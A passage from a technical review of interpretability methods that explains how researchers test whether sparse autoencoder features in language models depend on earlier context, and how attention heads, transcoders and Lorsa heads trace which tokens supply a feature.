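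TFA learned its attention weights to reduce its own error, so they need not match the weights of any head in the model and may not show which earlier tokens mattered to it. For example, if the model copied the water component at "bank" from "river", and an earlier sentence mentioned a ferry, TFA could rebuild that component from "ferry" just as well.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a direction counts as novel whenever earlier activations contain nothing similar, even if the current word didn't supply it. The "edge of a river" direction that the MLP wrote at "bank" appears at no earlier token, so TFA would probably put it in the novel part, even though it depends on "river".

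A related problem is that a Persistent SAE's state can stay positive after the information has left the model's own activation. When a slow feature is "on" at some token, researchers should check whether it activated there or only carried over an earlier value.

### Choosing a design

| Question | Suitable design | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What does this token have that earlier activations lack? | TFA, novel part | it can include results that depend on context |
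| How does a story or conversation develop? | TFA, predictable part | too many entries to read one by one, and smooth partly by design |
| Which features last, and for how long? | Persistent SAE | most rates are short, so check for repeated activation |
| What is the subject at this point in the text? | Persistent SAE, slowest features | averaging an ordinary SAE's features can do better if all of them are available |
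| Do two passages concern the same thing? | Cross-Chunk | it finds shared content, not information that attention moved |
| Does a passage contain some kind of reasoning, whatever the wording? | Mean-Chunk | it can't point to the sentence |
| What characterizes a turn in a long chat? | turn-averaged SAE, or nested if single tokens also matter | distinctive details disappear from the averages |
| What does a reasoning step add? | step-level SAE | it describes the text, not the activations of the model that wrote it |
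| Which earlier word changed this token's vector? | none of these; use a per-token SAE and change the text | the SAE alone can't identify the source |

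## Testing whether a feature depends on context

To find out whether earlier text affects a feature, researchers have to change the text. Most features are labeled by an easier method, in which a person or, often, a language model reads the passages where the feature fires most strongly and writes down what they have in common. But in ordinary text, certain words tend to appear with certain subjects, so a feature that fires on "river", "boat" and "flood" in articles about rivers could be responding to those three words or to the subject of the articles, and its strongest examples would look the same in both cases.

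The examples also leave out every text where the feature doesn't activate, so a feature whose examples are all harmful requests may still not activate on most harmful requests. And the examples can only come from texts that someone has scanned. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a language model that runs its own tests on SAE features. For one feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 45 examples on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, were the word "the". The agent ran the whole vocabulary through the model one token at a time and found 22 tokens that activated the feature, including "inthe" and the Italian "Nei" and "Nella" (both "in the"). None of the 22 appeared in the 45 examples. Perhaps the examples were uses of "the" after "in", which would make the feature partly context-driven, but someone who had only those examples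 would probably have labeled it "the".

### Two tokens and two contexts

The basic test varies the token and the context separately. For example, "bank" and "branch" can each follow "the river" or "the savings", which gives four phrases to compare. Each number below is invented and represents a feature's mean activation on the last word of a phrase, over many sentences containing that phrase.

| Token | Context A (river) | Context B (savings) |
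|---|---|---|
| bank | 8 | 1 |
| branch | 7 | 0 |

Moving from context A to context B lowers the activation by 7 for both words. Moving from "bank" to "branch" lowers it by only 1 in both contexts:

$$\text{context effect} = \frac{(8-1)+(7-0)}{2} = 7, \qquad \text{token effect} = \frac{(8-7)+(1-0)}{2} = 1$$

This feature is mostly context-driven. If the scores had been 8 and 7 for "bank" and 1 and 0 for "branch", the sizes of the two effects would be swapped and the feature would be mostly token-driven.

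These averages can hide a third case. Suppose the feature fires at 8 on "bank" in the river context and at 0 in the other three cells. Both effects are then 4, although neither the word nor the context activates the feature alone. The interaction, which is the context effect for "bank" minus the context effect for "branch", distinguishes this case because it is 8 here and 0 in the table. The "edge of a river" direction, which needs both the word and the water component, would behave like this.

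An SAE can also produce an interaction that the model did not compute. Suppose "bank" adds 4 to a feature's input, a river context adds 4, and the feature's bias is −4. The total is 4 with both, 0 with either alone, and −4 with neither, so the effects of the word and the context are additive. The SAE then sets the negative total to zero, which leaves the feature active only when both are present, so it appears to detect the combination. It therefore helps to record the value before this step as well as the activation.

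The contextual clue has to come before the token, because the causal mask prevents later words from affecting the token's vector. The token should also be at the same position in every text, or a position signal could cause the difference in the feature's activation. One pair of sentences is not enough, since the two may differ in unintended ways.

### The full procedure

Four more tests narrow down what kind of context or wording the feature needs.

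| Test | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the token, change the context | activation changes | the token alone determines the activation |
| | activation stays the same | the feature depends on whatever differed between these contexts |
| Keep the context, change the token | activation stays high | the feature needs that token |
| | activation disappears | the feature follows the context whatever the current word is |
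| Cut earlier text away step by step | still fires on the last few tokens | the feature needs long-range context |
| | stops firing | the remaining words are enough |
| Paste its typical words into unrelated text | fires | the feature needs the original subject |
| | stays off | the words are enough wherever they appear |
| Express the same meaning in other words | fires | those particular words are necessary |
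| | stays off | the feature responds to the meaning in any wording |
| Try the concept in another domain | fires | the feature is limited to the first domain |
| | stays off | the feature covers the concept in general |

Researchers should choose an activation threshold before running the tests. If any nonzero activation qualifies, a feature that reaches 20 in its usual texts and only 0.3 after a paraphrase counts as active in both.

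### The same word with two meanings

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,112 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair share a word that is a single token in GPT-2 Small, so the token stays fixed while the context changes. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" can mean outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other.

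The researchers place each sentence in a template that has a separate slot for the target word, and they read the SAE at that slot. This matters for a sentence like "The space between his teeth", where the clue comes after the word. For each pair, they check whether the most active feature is the same both times. The percentages below follow from their results for public SAEs:

| Model | Same top feature when the meaning is the same | Same top feature when the meanings differ |
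|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

In Pythia and Gemma, a change of meaning hardly affected the top feature. These SAEs may still have features for the separate meanings. The most active feature at a word may represent the word itself, in which case it should be active for both meanings while weaker features distinguish them. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may reflect something other than meaning, and suggest comparing all the active features instead.

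They also report specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. In GPT-2 Small, specificity improved from around layer 6 onward, and it was higher for attention outputs than for MLP outputs or the residual stream. The researchers conclude that attention helps separate meanings. Attention must do so, because no other component brings in information from other tokens, but specificity is weak evidence for this. The researchers themselves calculate that an SAE with a randomly selected top feature would have a specificity of almost 100 percent. The attention-output SAE also kept the same top feature less often when the meaning stayed the same, so part of its high specificity may be instability.

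ReLU SAEs ranked above JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on the benchmark. This is weak evidence about the SAEs that people normally use, because the ReLU SAE in the comparison had 531 active features per token, in a model whose activations have only 768 dimensions.

### Cutting the text short

Shortening a text shows how much of it a feature needs. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) came across this question in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* while studying how reliably a feature fires on texts that resemble its own examples. For each feature, they collected 15 examples and cut each one down to the activating token plus ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts, and the feature's sensitivity was the share of these that activated it.

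Many features failed before this test began, because they no longer fired on their own shortened examples. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if at least 90 percent of its examples still worked, so failing on two of 15 was enough to exclude it. In SAEBench, a public benchmark with many SAE designs, this removed about 35 percent of the features. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it removed far more, and the share grew with the size of the SAE:

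| Features in the SAE | Share excluded |
|---|---|
| 65,000 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 73% |
| 1 million | 79% |

The excluded features may be the most interesting ones for studying context, since they would include any feature that needs more than ten earlier tokens. The researchers note that their filter may favor simpler features. But some features may have been excluded for other reasons, so the table doesn't show how many need long context. Cutting a text also moves the token close to the beginning, where position signals and attention sinks have the largest effect, and some features may have been only barely active in the full text.

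Replacing the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length, instead of deleting it, can separate these explanations. If the feature fires again, it probably depended on distance from the start, and if it stays off, it probably depended on what the earlier text was about. Keeping only the last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or more tokens then gives a rough estimate of how far back the feature's context reaches.

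Most of the features that passed the filter did well. In one SAE with a million features, Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although the 82 are only 6 percent of those they examined.

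The failures seem to be real. Human raters who did not know the source of each text judged 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 percent for real examples. But about 30 percent of all generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the word meant to activate the feature, and failures were more common in texts with short openings. Some features may therefore have failed to activate because they had too little context.

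A feature may also stay off in a suitable text because of feature absorption. Sparsity favors activating a narrow feature in place of a broad one, so a mathematics feature may stay off on algebra because an algebra feature is already active. Before concluding that a change of context turned a feature off, one should check which other features came on.

### A feature that needs "Despite"

A single earlier word is sometimes enough context to activate a feature. Liu and colleagues ran 255,994 tokens through Gemma 2 2B, each preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker, and none activated feature 3450 in layer 18. A test that uses only single tokens, like Dooms and Wilhelm's, would have shown that the feature does not depend on the current token alone, but not what it responds to.

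The agent then put "Despite" in front of the tokens. Four tokens in a random sample of 50,000 activated the feature, and 39 did in the full vocabulary. The maximum activation was 9.75, for "soundness", while "flawless" reached 9.06 and "reassurance" 6.75. These are good qualities that someone might mention before describing a problem.

"Flawless" scores 9.06 after "Despite" and 0 alone, while almost any other token scores 0 in both cases. In a two-by-two table of these scores, the context effect and the token effect are both about 4.5, and the interaction is 9.06. The feature therefore needs both the right earlier word and the right current word. The agent tested the whole vocabulary for this feature only after "Despite", so tests with "although" and "in spite of" are still needed to find out whether the feature responds to "Despite" specifically or to concessions in general.

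For a single feature, the agent's scans used on average 87 percent fewer input tokens than the scan behind Neuronpedia's examples. For 100 features, they used 86 percent more, mostly because the agent ran 29 follow-up scans for five of the features.

Liu and colleagues also have a useful way to score a label. A language model writes some texts that should activate the feature according to the label, and some similar texts that should not. Top-activating examples can't provide these near misses. If the label is right, only the first group activates the feature. The score is the harmonic mean of the two groups' success rates, so if every text in the first group activates the feature but half of the near misses do too, the label gets 0.67.

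### Typical words in unrelated text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that appear to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing texts that reason step by step with ordinary texts and picking the features that differ most. But reasoning texts contain words like "wait", "but" and "let" more often, so this comparison can't separate reasoning from its vocabulary.

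For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers chose the 100 features with the largest difference. They found the tokens and short phrases that activated each feature most, and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried placing the words at the start, spreading them through the text, replacing existing words, and inserting them together with the words that usually came before them. They classified each feature based on the insertion method that had the largest effect.

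The effect size was Cohen's $d$, the increase in mean activation divided by the standard deviation. A $d$ of at least 0.8 counted as strong and a $d$ of at least 0.2 as weak, provided that the difference was statistically significant. The ranges below cover the layers and the two reasoning datasets:

| Model | Strong effect | Any effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
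| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

A few words were often enough to activate a supposed reasoning feature in the models at the top of the table, but strong effects were rare in the two Gemma 2 models. The headline range of 45 to 90 percent includes weak effects and comes only from the first three models.

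The test probably overstates how much the words matter. Taking the best of several methods makes a chance effect more likely. The test compared against the same text with no words inserted, so it can't separate the effect of these particular words from the effect of inserting any words. In the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the methods, placing words at the very start worked best for about 70 percent of the features, and activations there are already unusual. Inserting random words as a control would help.

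The effect size also doesn't measure how strongly the feature fires relative to its usual level in reasoning text. Suppose a feature is almost always off in web text, with a standard deviation of 1, and the inserted words raise its mean activation by 1. That counts as a strong effect even if the feature reaches 20 in reasoning text. In that case, the context accounts for most of the activation.

### The same meaning in other words

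Features that didn't respond to the inserted words went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, examined each feature's examples and proposed what activated it. It then wrote ordinary texts meant to activate the feature by mistake, and reworded the reasoning texts to try to turn the feature off without changing their meaning. An ordinary text counted as a success if the feature's activation was above half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a rewording counted if the activation was below 5 percent of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early after three successes of each kind.

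None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed, nor did any of the 117 from the other three models. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". This is strong evidence against labeling any of these features simply as "reasoning".

The search for counterexamples is much weaker evidence about how often the features are wrong, because a determined search would probably also find three failures of each kind for a feature that is right most of the time. It would be useful to run the same search on features with well-established labels and see how many survive. All the texts were only 64 tokens long, so there was little chance of detecting a feature that follows a long argument.

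Ma and colleagues offer a theory of why SAEs might prefer simple cues. They write an activation from a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything else about the reasoning. The cue always has the same direction. The rest varies from text to text and is random noise spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. All the directions are perpendicular, and the SAE already has one feature for each.

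A penalty of $\lambda$ on total activity then lowers the size of every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes any component smaller than that. The cue therefore comes out as $a - \lambda/2$. The other components have a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so when $k$ is large, most of them disappear. On average, the squared length that survives from all of them together is at most

$$b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

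where $\phi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution.

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, the cue keeps 0.75 of its strength. If the rest is spread over 100 directions, its components have a typical size of 0.1, and only the few above 0.25 survive, leaving about 0.2 percent of the squared length. If it is spread over four, about 42 percent remains. A similar result has been proved for TopK SAEs, which can keep at most 19 percent with 20 active features and 2,000 directions.

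The calculation is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the cue has one fixed direction and reasoning has none. If a model had a fixed direction for "checking an earlier step", an SAE could find it as easily as the direction for "wait". The theory therefore explains what would happen if reasoning were spread over many directions, but it doesn't show that reasoning is spread this way. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

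They also limit their conclusions to single features that researchers selected by comparing two kinds of text. The results don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it, or information about reasoning that the model spreads over many features or represents nonlinearly.

### When the cue is part of the concept

One reply to these tests is that a word can be part of how a model represents a concept. For example, a negation feature should fire when "not" is inserted into an unrelated sentence, because the sentence now contains a negation. The feature would count as token-driven under the insertion test, but the label "negation" would still be right. Similarly, writing "wait" may be how a model starts to reconsider a step. A rewording without "wait" may mean the same thing to a reader but put the model in a different state.

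Ma and colleagues accept part of this, writing that word patterns can be "a genuine part of how reasoning is expressed". But they object that a feature for "wait" would also separate reasoning from other text, and strengthening it could make a model write "wait" and then reconsider, even if the feature represented only the word. An effect on the model's behavior therefore can't show by itself whether a feature represents reasoning or only a word.

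A better test keeps the word and changes how the text uses it. One can compare a feature's activation on the last word of three texts:

- "7 × 8 = 54. Wait"
- "7 × 8 = 56. Wait"
- "The bus is late. Wait"

A feature for the word "wait" fires on all three. A feature for "wait" in calculations fires on the first two. If a feature fires only on the first, and does so again with other errors and other cue words, there is fairly strong evidence that it tracks mistakes. If it also fires only when a cue word is present, as seemed true of per-token features in the test of backtracking without "wait", then "a cue word after an error" is a more accurate label than "wait" or "backtracking".

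A feature's effect on the model's output can also differ from what activates it. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features for which they had reliable descriptions of both. For 71 percent, the two descriptions did not express the same concept. One feature responded to tourism and raised the probability of destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". A feature that only certain words can activate may therefore still have a broader role. The exact percentage is uncertain because a language model helped sort the features, and two human raters agreed on the category for only 70 percent of a smaller sample.

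### Another domain

A feature may pass every test on one kind of text and fail on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages and questions about them, some of which can't be answered from the passage.

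On new SQuAD questions, the best single features in layer 31 were right about 80 percent of the time. A linear probe on the raw activations was right about 90 percent of the time. The researchers then applied the same features and the same probe to other datasets:

- On IDK, which has questions in a similar style, a few of the features did as well as the probe.
- On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, the features did badly.
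- On equations with or without an unknown variable, several features and the probe did well.
- On questions about the age of a real celebrity or an invented person, some features did well, but the probe did badly.

Rewording the instructions in five ways made little difference, so the features were not tied to one template. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single feature elsewhere.

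When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature for each that was more than 80 percent accurate on it. Suitable features therefore existed, but the search on SQuAD missed them. The researchers suspect that training objectives and feature splitting are the cause. The model may also not represent "answerable" as a single concept, even though the people who built the datasets treated it as one. Recognizing a celebrity's name and noticing that a variable has no value are different tasks, and there is no obvious reason for a model to represent both in the same way.

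Translation is a simpler change of domain. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that almost perfectly separated English texts containing "living room" from other texts, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUC fell to 0.64. In a further test of the phrase in English and 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. A suitable label would be "the English phrase 'living room'", but a list of English examples would not have suggested that the feature was restricted to English.

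### A wrong label or missing information

When a feature fails one of these tests, its label may be wrong, or the information may not be in the activation. A probe on the raw activation can help distinguish these two explanations because it doesn't depend on what the SAE has learned.

In the "river bank" example, the vector at "bank" has a component of 2.0 along the water direction, compared with 0 in "the savings bank". If the water feature had a bias of −2.5 instead of −0.5, its activation would be 0 in both phrases, and someone looking only at the SAE might conclude that "river" had no effect on the vector at "bank". A probe trained on many such residual stream vectors would easily separate the two contexts.

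| Probe on the raw activation | SAE features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | the tested feature also succeeds, but its label says something else | the label is wrong |
| succeeds | the tested feature fails, another one succeeds | the SAE has the information in a different feature |
| succeeds | no single feature succeeds, but several together do | the information is spread over several features |
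| succeeds | all features together fail | the SAE has missed the information |
| fails | all fail | the information may be absent from this token and layer |

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but had the wrong automatically generated description, "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it and might have concluded that the SAE had no such feature.

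The probe needs the same controls as the feature. To test context, all of its training examples should have the same current token. Otherwise it can succeed by recognizing the token, without using any information about earlier text. Probes can also learn an accidental difference between two sets of texts. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a period, and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe also relied on punctuation.

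Probes on raw activations usually work better than probes on SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two across 113 classification tasks, reading both at the last token. When they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including SAE probes as an option slightly lowered average performance. So if a well-trained probe on raw activations finds nothing, a search through the SAE features probably won't either.

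But a probe can also fail when the information is present. The probe that Heindrich and colleagues trained on SQuAD did badly on questions about celebrities, even though a feature of the same model predicted whether the person was real with more than 80 percent accuracy. The probe had learned the wrong direction for finding that information. One should therefore train a new probe on examples from the new domain before concluding that the information is missing. If that probe also fails, the information may still be at another token or layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

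## Tracing which tokens and heads supplied a feature

Changing the text can show that "river" affects a feature at "bank", but not which heads carried the information or whether it passed through another token on the way. To find the route, researchers hold the attention weights fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did, and also fix the normalization factors. Doubling a source feature then doubles what every head copies from it, so the source feature's effect on a feature at a later token is a sum with one term per head.

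### Head loadings

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call these terms head loadings. They train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ one layer later, the part of the effect that goes through attention is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, \alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

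- $h$ runs over the attention heads in the layer between the two features.
- $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features.
- $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their decoder directions, written here as columns.
- $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, which together form its OV circuit.
- $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the positions of the two tokens, and $\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$ is the attention weight that the head at $p_t$ gives to $p_s$.

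The part in brackets measures how much of the source direction the head turns into the target direction.

Suppose a "river" feature has an activation of 2 at "river", and two heads copy from it to the water feature at "bank". The numbers are invented. The third column below shows the bracketed part of the formula.

| Head | Attention weight on "river" | OV match | Water added at "bank" | Head loading | Share |
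|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 × 0.67 = 2.0 | 3.8 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.4 | 0.8 | 17% |

The water component is now 2.4. With the earlier bias of −0.5, the water feature's activation is 1.9, and multiplying the water component each head added by 1.9 gives the loadings. Head 2 attends to "river" more strongly than head 1 but supplies much less of the feature, so a reader relying on a map of attention weights would pick the wrong head.

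For a given target, the factor $a_t$ is the same for every head and source, so it doesn't affect the shares. The formula uses the target's decoder direction rather than its encoder direction. These differ in a real SAE, so the loadings may not add up to the target's activation even after dividing by $a_t$.

Sometimes the heads are the only clear difference between two cases. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow or red and found that broadly similar "banana" features fed different targets through different sets of heads.

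### Brackets and "WebM" in GPT-2

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) traced context-driven features in GPT-2 Small to their sources. One of these features activates on tokens inside square brackets. In texts like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for the opening bracket supplied 104 percent of the activation at "1", 103 percent at "2" and 314 percent at "3".

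Shares above 100 percent are possible because other contributions are negative. At "3", which comes just after a closing bracket, a feature for "]" cancels much of what the opening brackets add. On average, 84 percent of the opening bracket's contribution went through a single head. That head attends to "[" less as the text continues, so nearby brackets contribute more than distant ones.

They also traced an induction feature in the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." The feature activates on the second "Web" and predicts "M". One feature at the first "M" supplied 35 percent of the activation, and seven weaker ones supplied another 33 percent. Most of this came through head 5.1. Kissane and colleagues had found that this head requires a match of at least two tokens, which this sentence provides because "in Web" occurs twice.

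### Why paths multiply

The head-loading formula works only for features one layer apart. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues connect features that may be many layers apart, and the weight of each connection is a sum over every route through OV circuits and residual connections. The researchers can compute the total efficiently by working backward from the target, but dividing it among the routes is much harder.

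In a model with 12 heads per layer, information at each layer can pass through any one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives 13 options. That makes 13³, or 2,197, possible routes over three layers and about 138 billion over ten. These figures don't include the different tokens a route can pass through.

An SAE at every layer avoids this because every route must pass through features at each layer. If information from "muddy" reaches "bank" through "river", the trace has two attention steps, with a feature for muddiness at "river" between them. Several heads may still share a step, but no step can contain a chain of heads.

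The disadvantage of residual-stream SAEs is that the MLPs between them are not linear. Kamath and colleagues estimate effects through an MLP from its gradient, the rate at which its output changes for a very small change in input. The earlier example neuron computes $\max(0,\ \text{bank} + \text{water} - 2.5)$. With "bank" at 1 and "water" at 2.0, its output is 0.5 and its gradient with respect to "water" is 1. The gradient method gives "water" a contribution of 2.0, although removing "water" would lower the output by only 0.5. In "the savings bank", the gradient is zero. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such attributions may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

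Transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, avoid the problem. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output from a few active features, so the strength of a direct connection between two features is the same in every text. Kamath and colleagues tried combining transcoders with SAEs on attention outputs, which also limits each step to one layer of attention. But errors accumulated in the residual stream across layers until unexplained error dominated the traces, so they chose residual-stream SAEs instead.

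### Features that several heads carry

Even a single attention step in a trace may involve many heads. One explanation is attention superposition, in which a layer has more attention functions than heads, so one function is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several functions. This is analogous to superposition in neurons. If it is common, a single head is often the wrong unit to interpret.

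Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested this with multi-token transcoders, which replace a layer's attention with features that have their own attention patterns. The method has three stages. First, an encoder computes how active feature $k$ is at each source token $j$, as in an SAE:

$$u_k(j) = \sigma(e_k \cdot x_j + c_k)$$

Next, the feature moves to later tokens. Each feature has a learned mixing weight $m_{k,h}$ for every head in the original layer, plus a weight $m_{k,0}$ for staying where it is. With $a^h_{ij}$ for the attention weight of head $h$ from token $i$ to token $j$, the feature's strength at its destination is

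$$f_k(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h m_{k,h}\, a^h_{ij} + m_{k,0}\, \delta_{ij} \Big)\, u_k(j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Finally, a decoder adds $f_k(i)$ times the feature's direction $d_k$ to the output at token $i$.

If a water feature has a strength of 3 at "river" and mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.5 for the two heads in the table above, its strength at "bank" is 3 × (0.8 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.80), or about 2.8. Jermyn and colleagues call the list of mixing weights a head-loading vector. Unlike the loadings of Kamath and colleagues, it is the same for every prompt.

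The researchers trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features rely mainly on the known induction heads, and many of these features have nearly identical mixing weights. Mixing weights can be negative, and some features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The researchers compare them to edge detectors but don't know what these features are for.

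Jermyn and colleagues then restricted each feature to a single head. At equal error, this usually required two to four times as many active features, and more of the features attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They count this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Some of the gap may instead arise because a mixture of heads can form more patterns than a single head can. For example, subtracting one head's pattern from another's can produce a pattern that no head has.

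A second experiment suggests that ordinary SAE features may be poorly suited to tracing. The researchers trained an encoder only as an SAE, then learned how to move its features through single heads. At all but the lowest L0, this method did no better than a single-head transcoder whose encoder could adapt to the movement, and it often did much worse. The SAE features were also harder to interpret. The features that best describe one token's vector may therefore not be the units that attention moves.

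### Thousands of one-dimensional heads

Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's own attention patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace those as well. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), takes the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict its output with thousands of small heads. Each head copies a single number from each earlier token and writes along a single direction:

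$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, \big(w_v^h \cdot x_j\big), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{TopK}} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

Here $A_{ij}^h$ is the Lorsa head's own attention weight, $w_v^h$ is the direction it reads, and $w_o^h$ is the direction it writes. Only the heads with the largest $z_i^h$ contribute at each token. The terms in the first sum show how much each earlier token supplied, so tracing a Lorsa head to its source tokens requires no separate attribution method.

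| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters compared with the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

He and colleagues gave queries and keys as many dimensions as in the original model, because accuracy fell sharply with fewer. To save parameters, they had groups of 64 or 128 heads share one QK circuit. Heads in the same group often have related functions, but because they attend to the same tokens, it is less clear that one can understand each head on its own.

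To measure interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each head from examples and predict its behavior on other texts. They compared Lorsa heads with features of attention-output SAEs in Pythia-160M, testing both activations and token contributions in each of the 12 layers. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15, so the two were about equally interpretable by this measure. Chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold.

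When Llama reads "36 + 62 =", three Lorsa heads copy information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Another three heads identify 62 in the same way. Other Lorsa heads attend from every later token in a sentence back to words about one subject, such as the presidency. He et al. suggest that these heads keep the subject available for predicting later words.

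They consider Lorsa better than SAEs for finding circuits, especially where several original heads compute a feature together. Their examples support this, but early attempts to find Lorsa heads that affect other Lorsa heads' queries or keys failed. In the conference version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report clean circuits across a whole toy transformer, along with heads that perform induction on characters instead of tokens.

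Like TFA, a Lorsa head can attend to a token that the original model did not use, because training rewards only a correct output. This matters less in multi-token transcoders, which use the original model's attention patterns.

Neuronpedia, a public tool, now has attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that use Lorsa heads for attention and transcoders for MLPs (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

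### How far functions spread

He and colleagues estimated how many original heads are needed to account for 90 percent of each Lorsa head's output in Pythia-160M. One original head was enough for about half of the Lorsa heads, while a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more than three. In the paper's main text, the share spread over several heads is about 25 percent, which matches the combined share that needed three or more. The 90 percent threshold is strict, because a Lorsa head that gets 85 percent of its output from one original head would count as needing more than one.

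Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) start from the model's weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. Every query and key piece spanned more than one head, but they call this weak evidence because their method lets pieces span all heads from the start.

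Their ablation is more convincing. One query piece in layer 1 is active on about 97 percent of tokens. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on this behavior. These heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream. This suggests that the behavior is spread across heads because a single head can copy only a small part of a token's vector, and several heads attending to the same token can copy more of it.

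The same heads also do other things. Even the head that attends most to the previous token gives it only about 60 percent of its attention, and it has a second behavior of attending to punctuation and line breaks. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found similar mixing in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. The paper excluded attention to sinks and sorted the rest into operations such as reading the previous token or copying. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of this remaining attention. The figure depends on the categories, because a single function that attends both near and far would count as two operations.

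The evidence that attention representations spread across layers is weaker. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on value vectors, which hold what a head would copy from each token. They joined the value vectors of all heads in a layer, using layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads in their 18-layer model. One SAE trained on both layers together needed about half the L0 of two separate SAEs at the same error. They call this significant evidence for representations that extend across layers.

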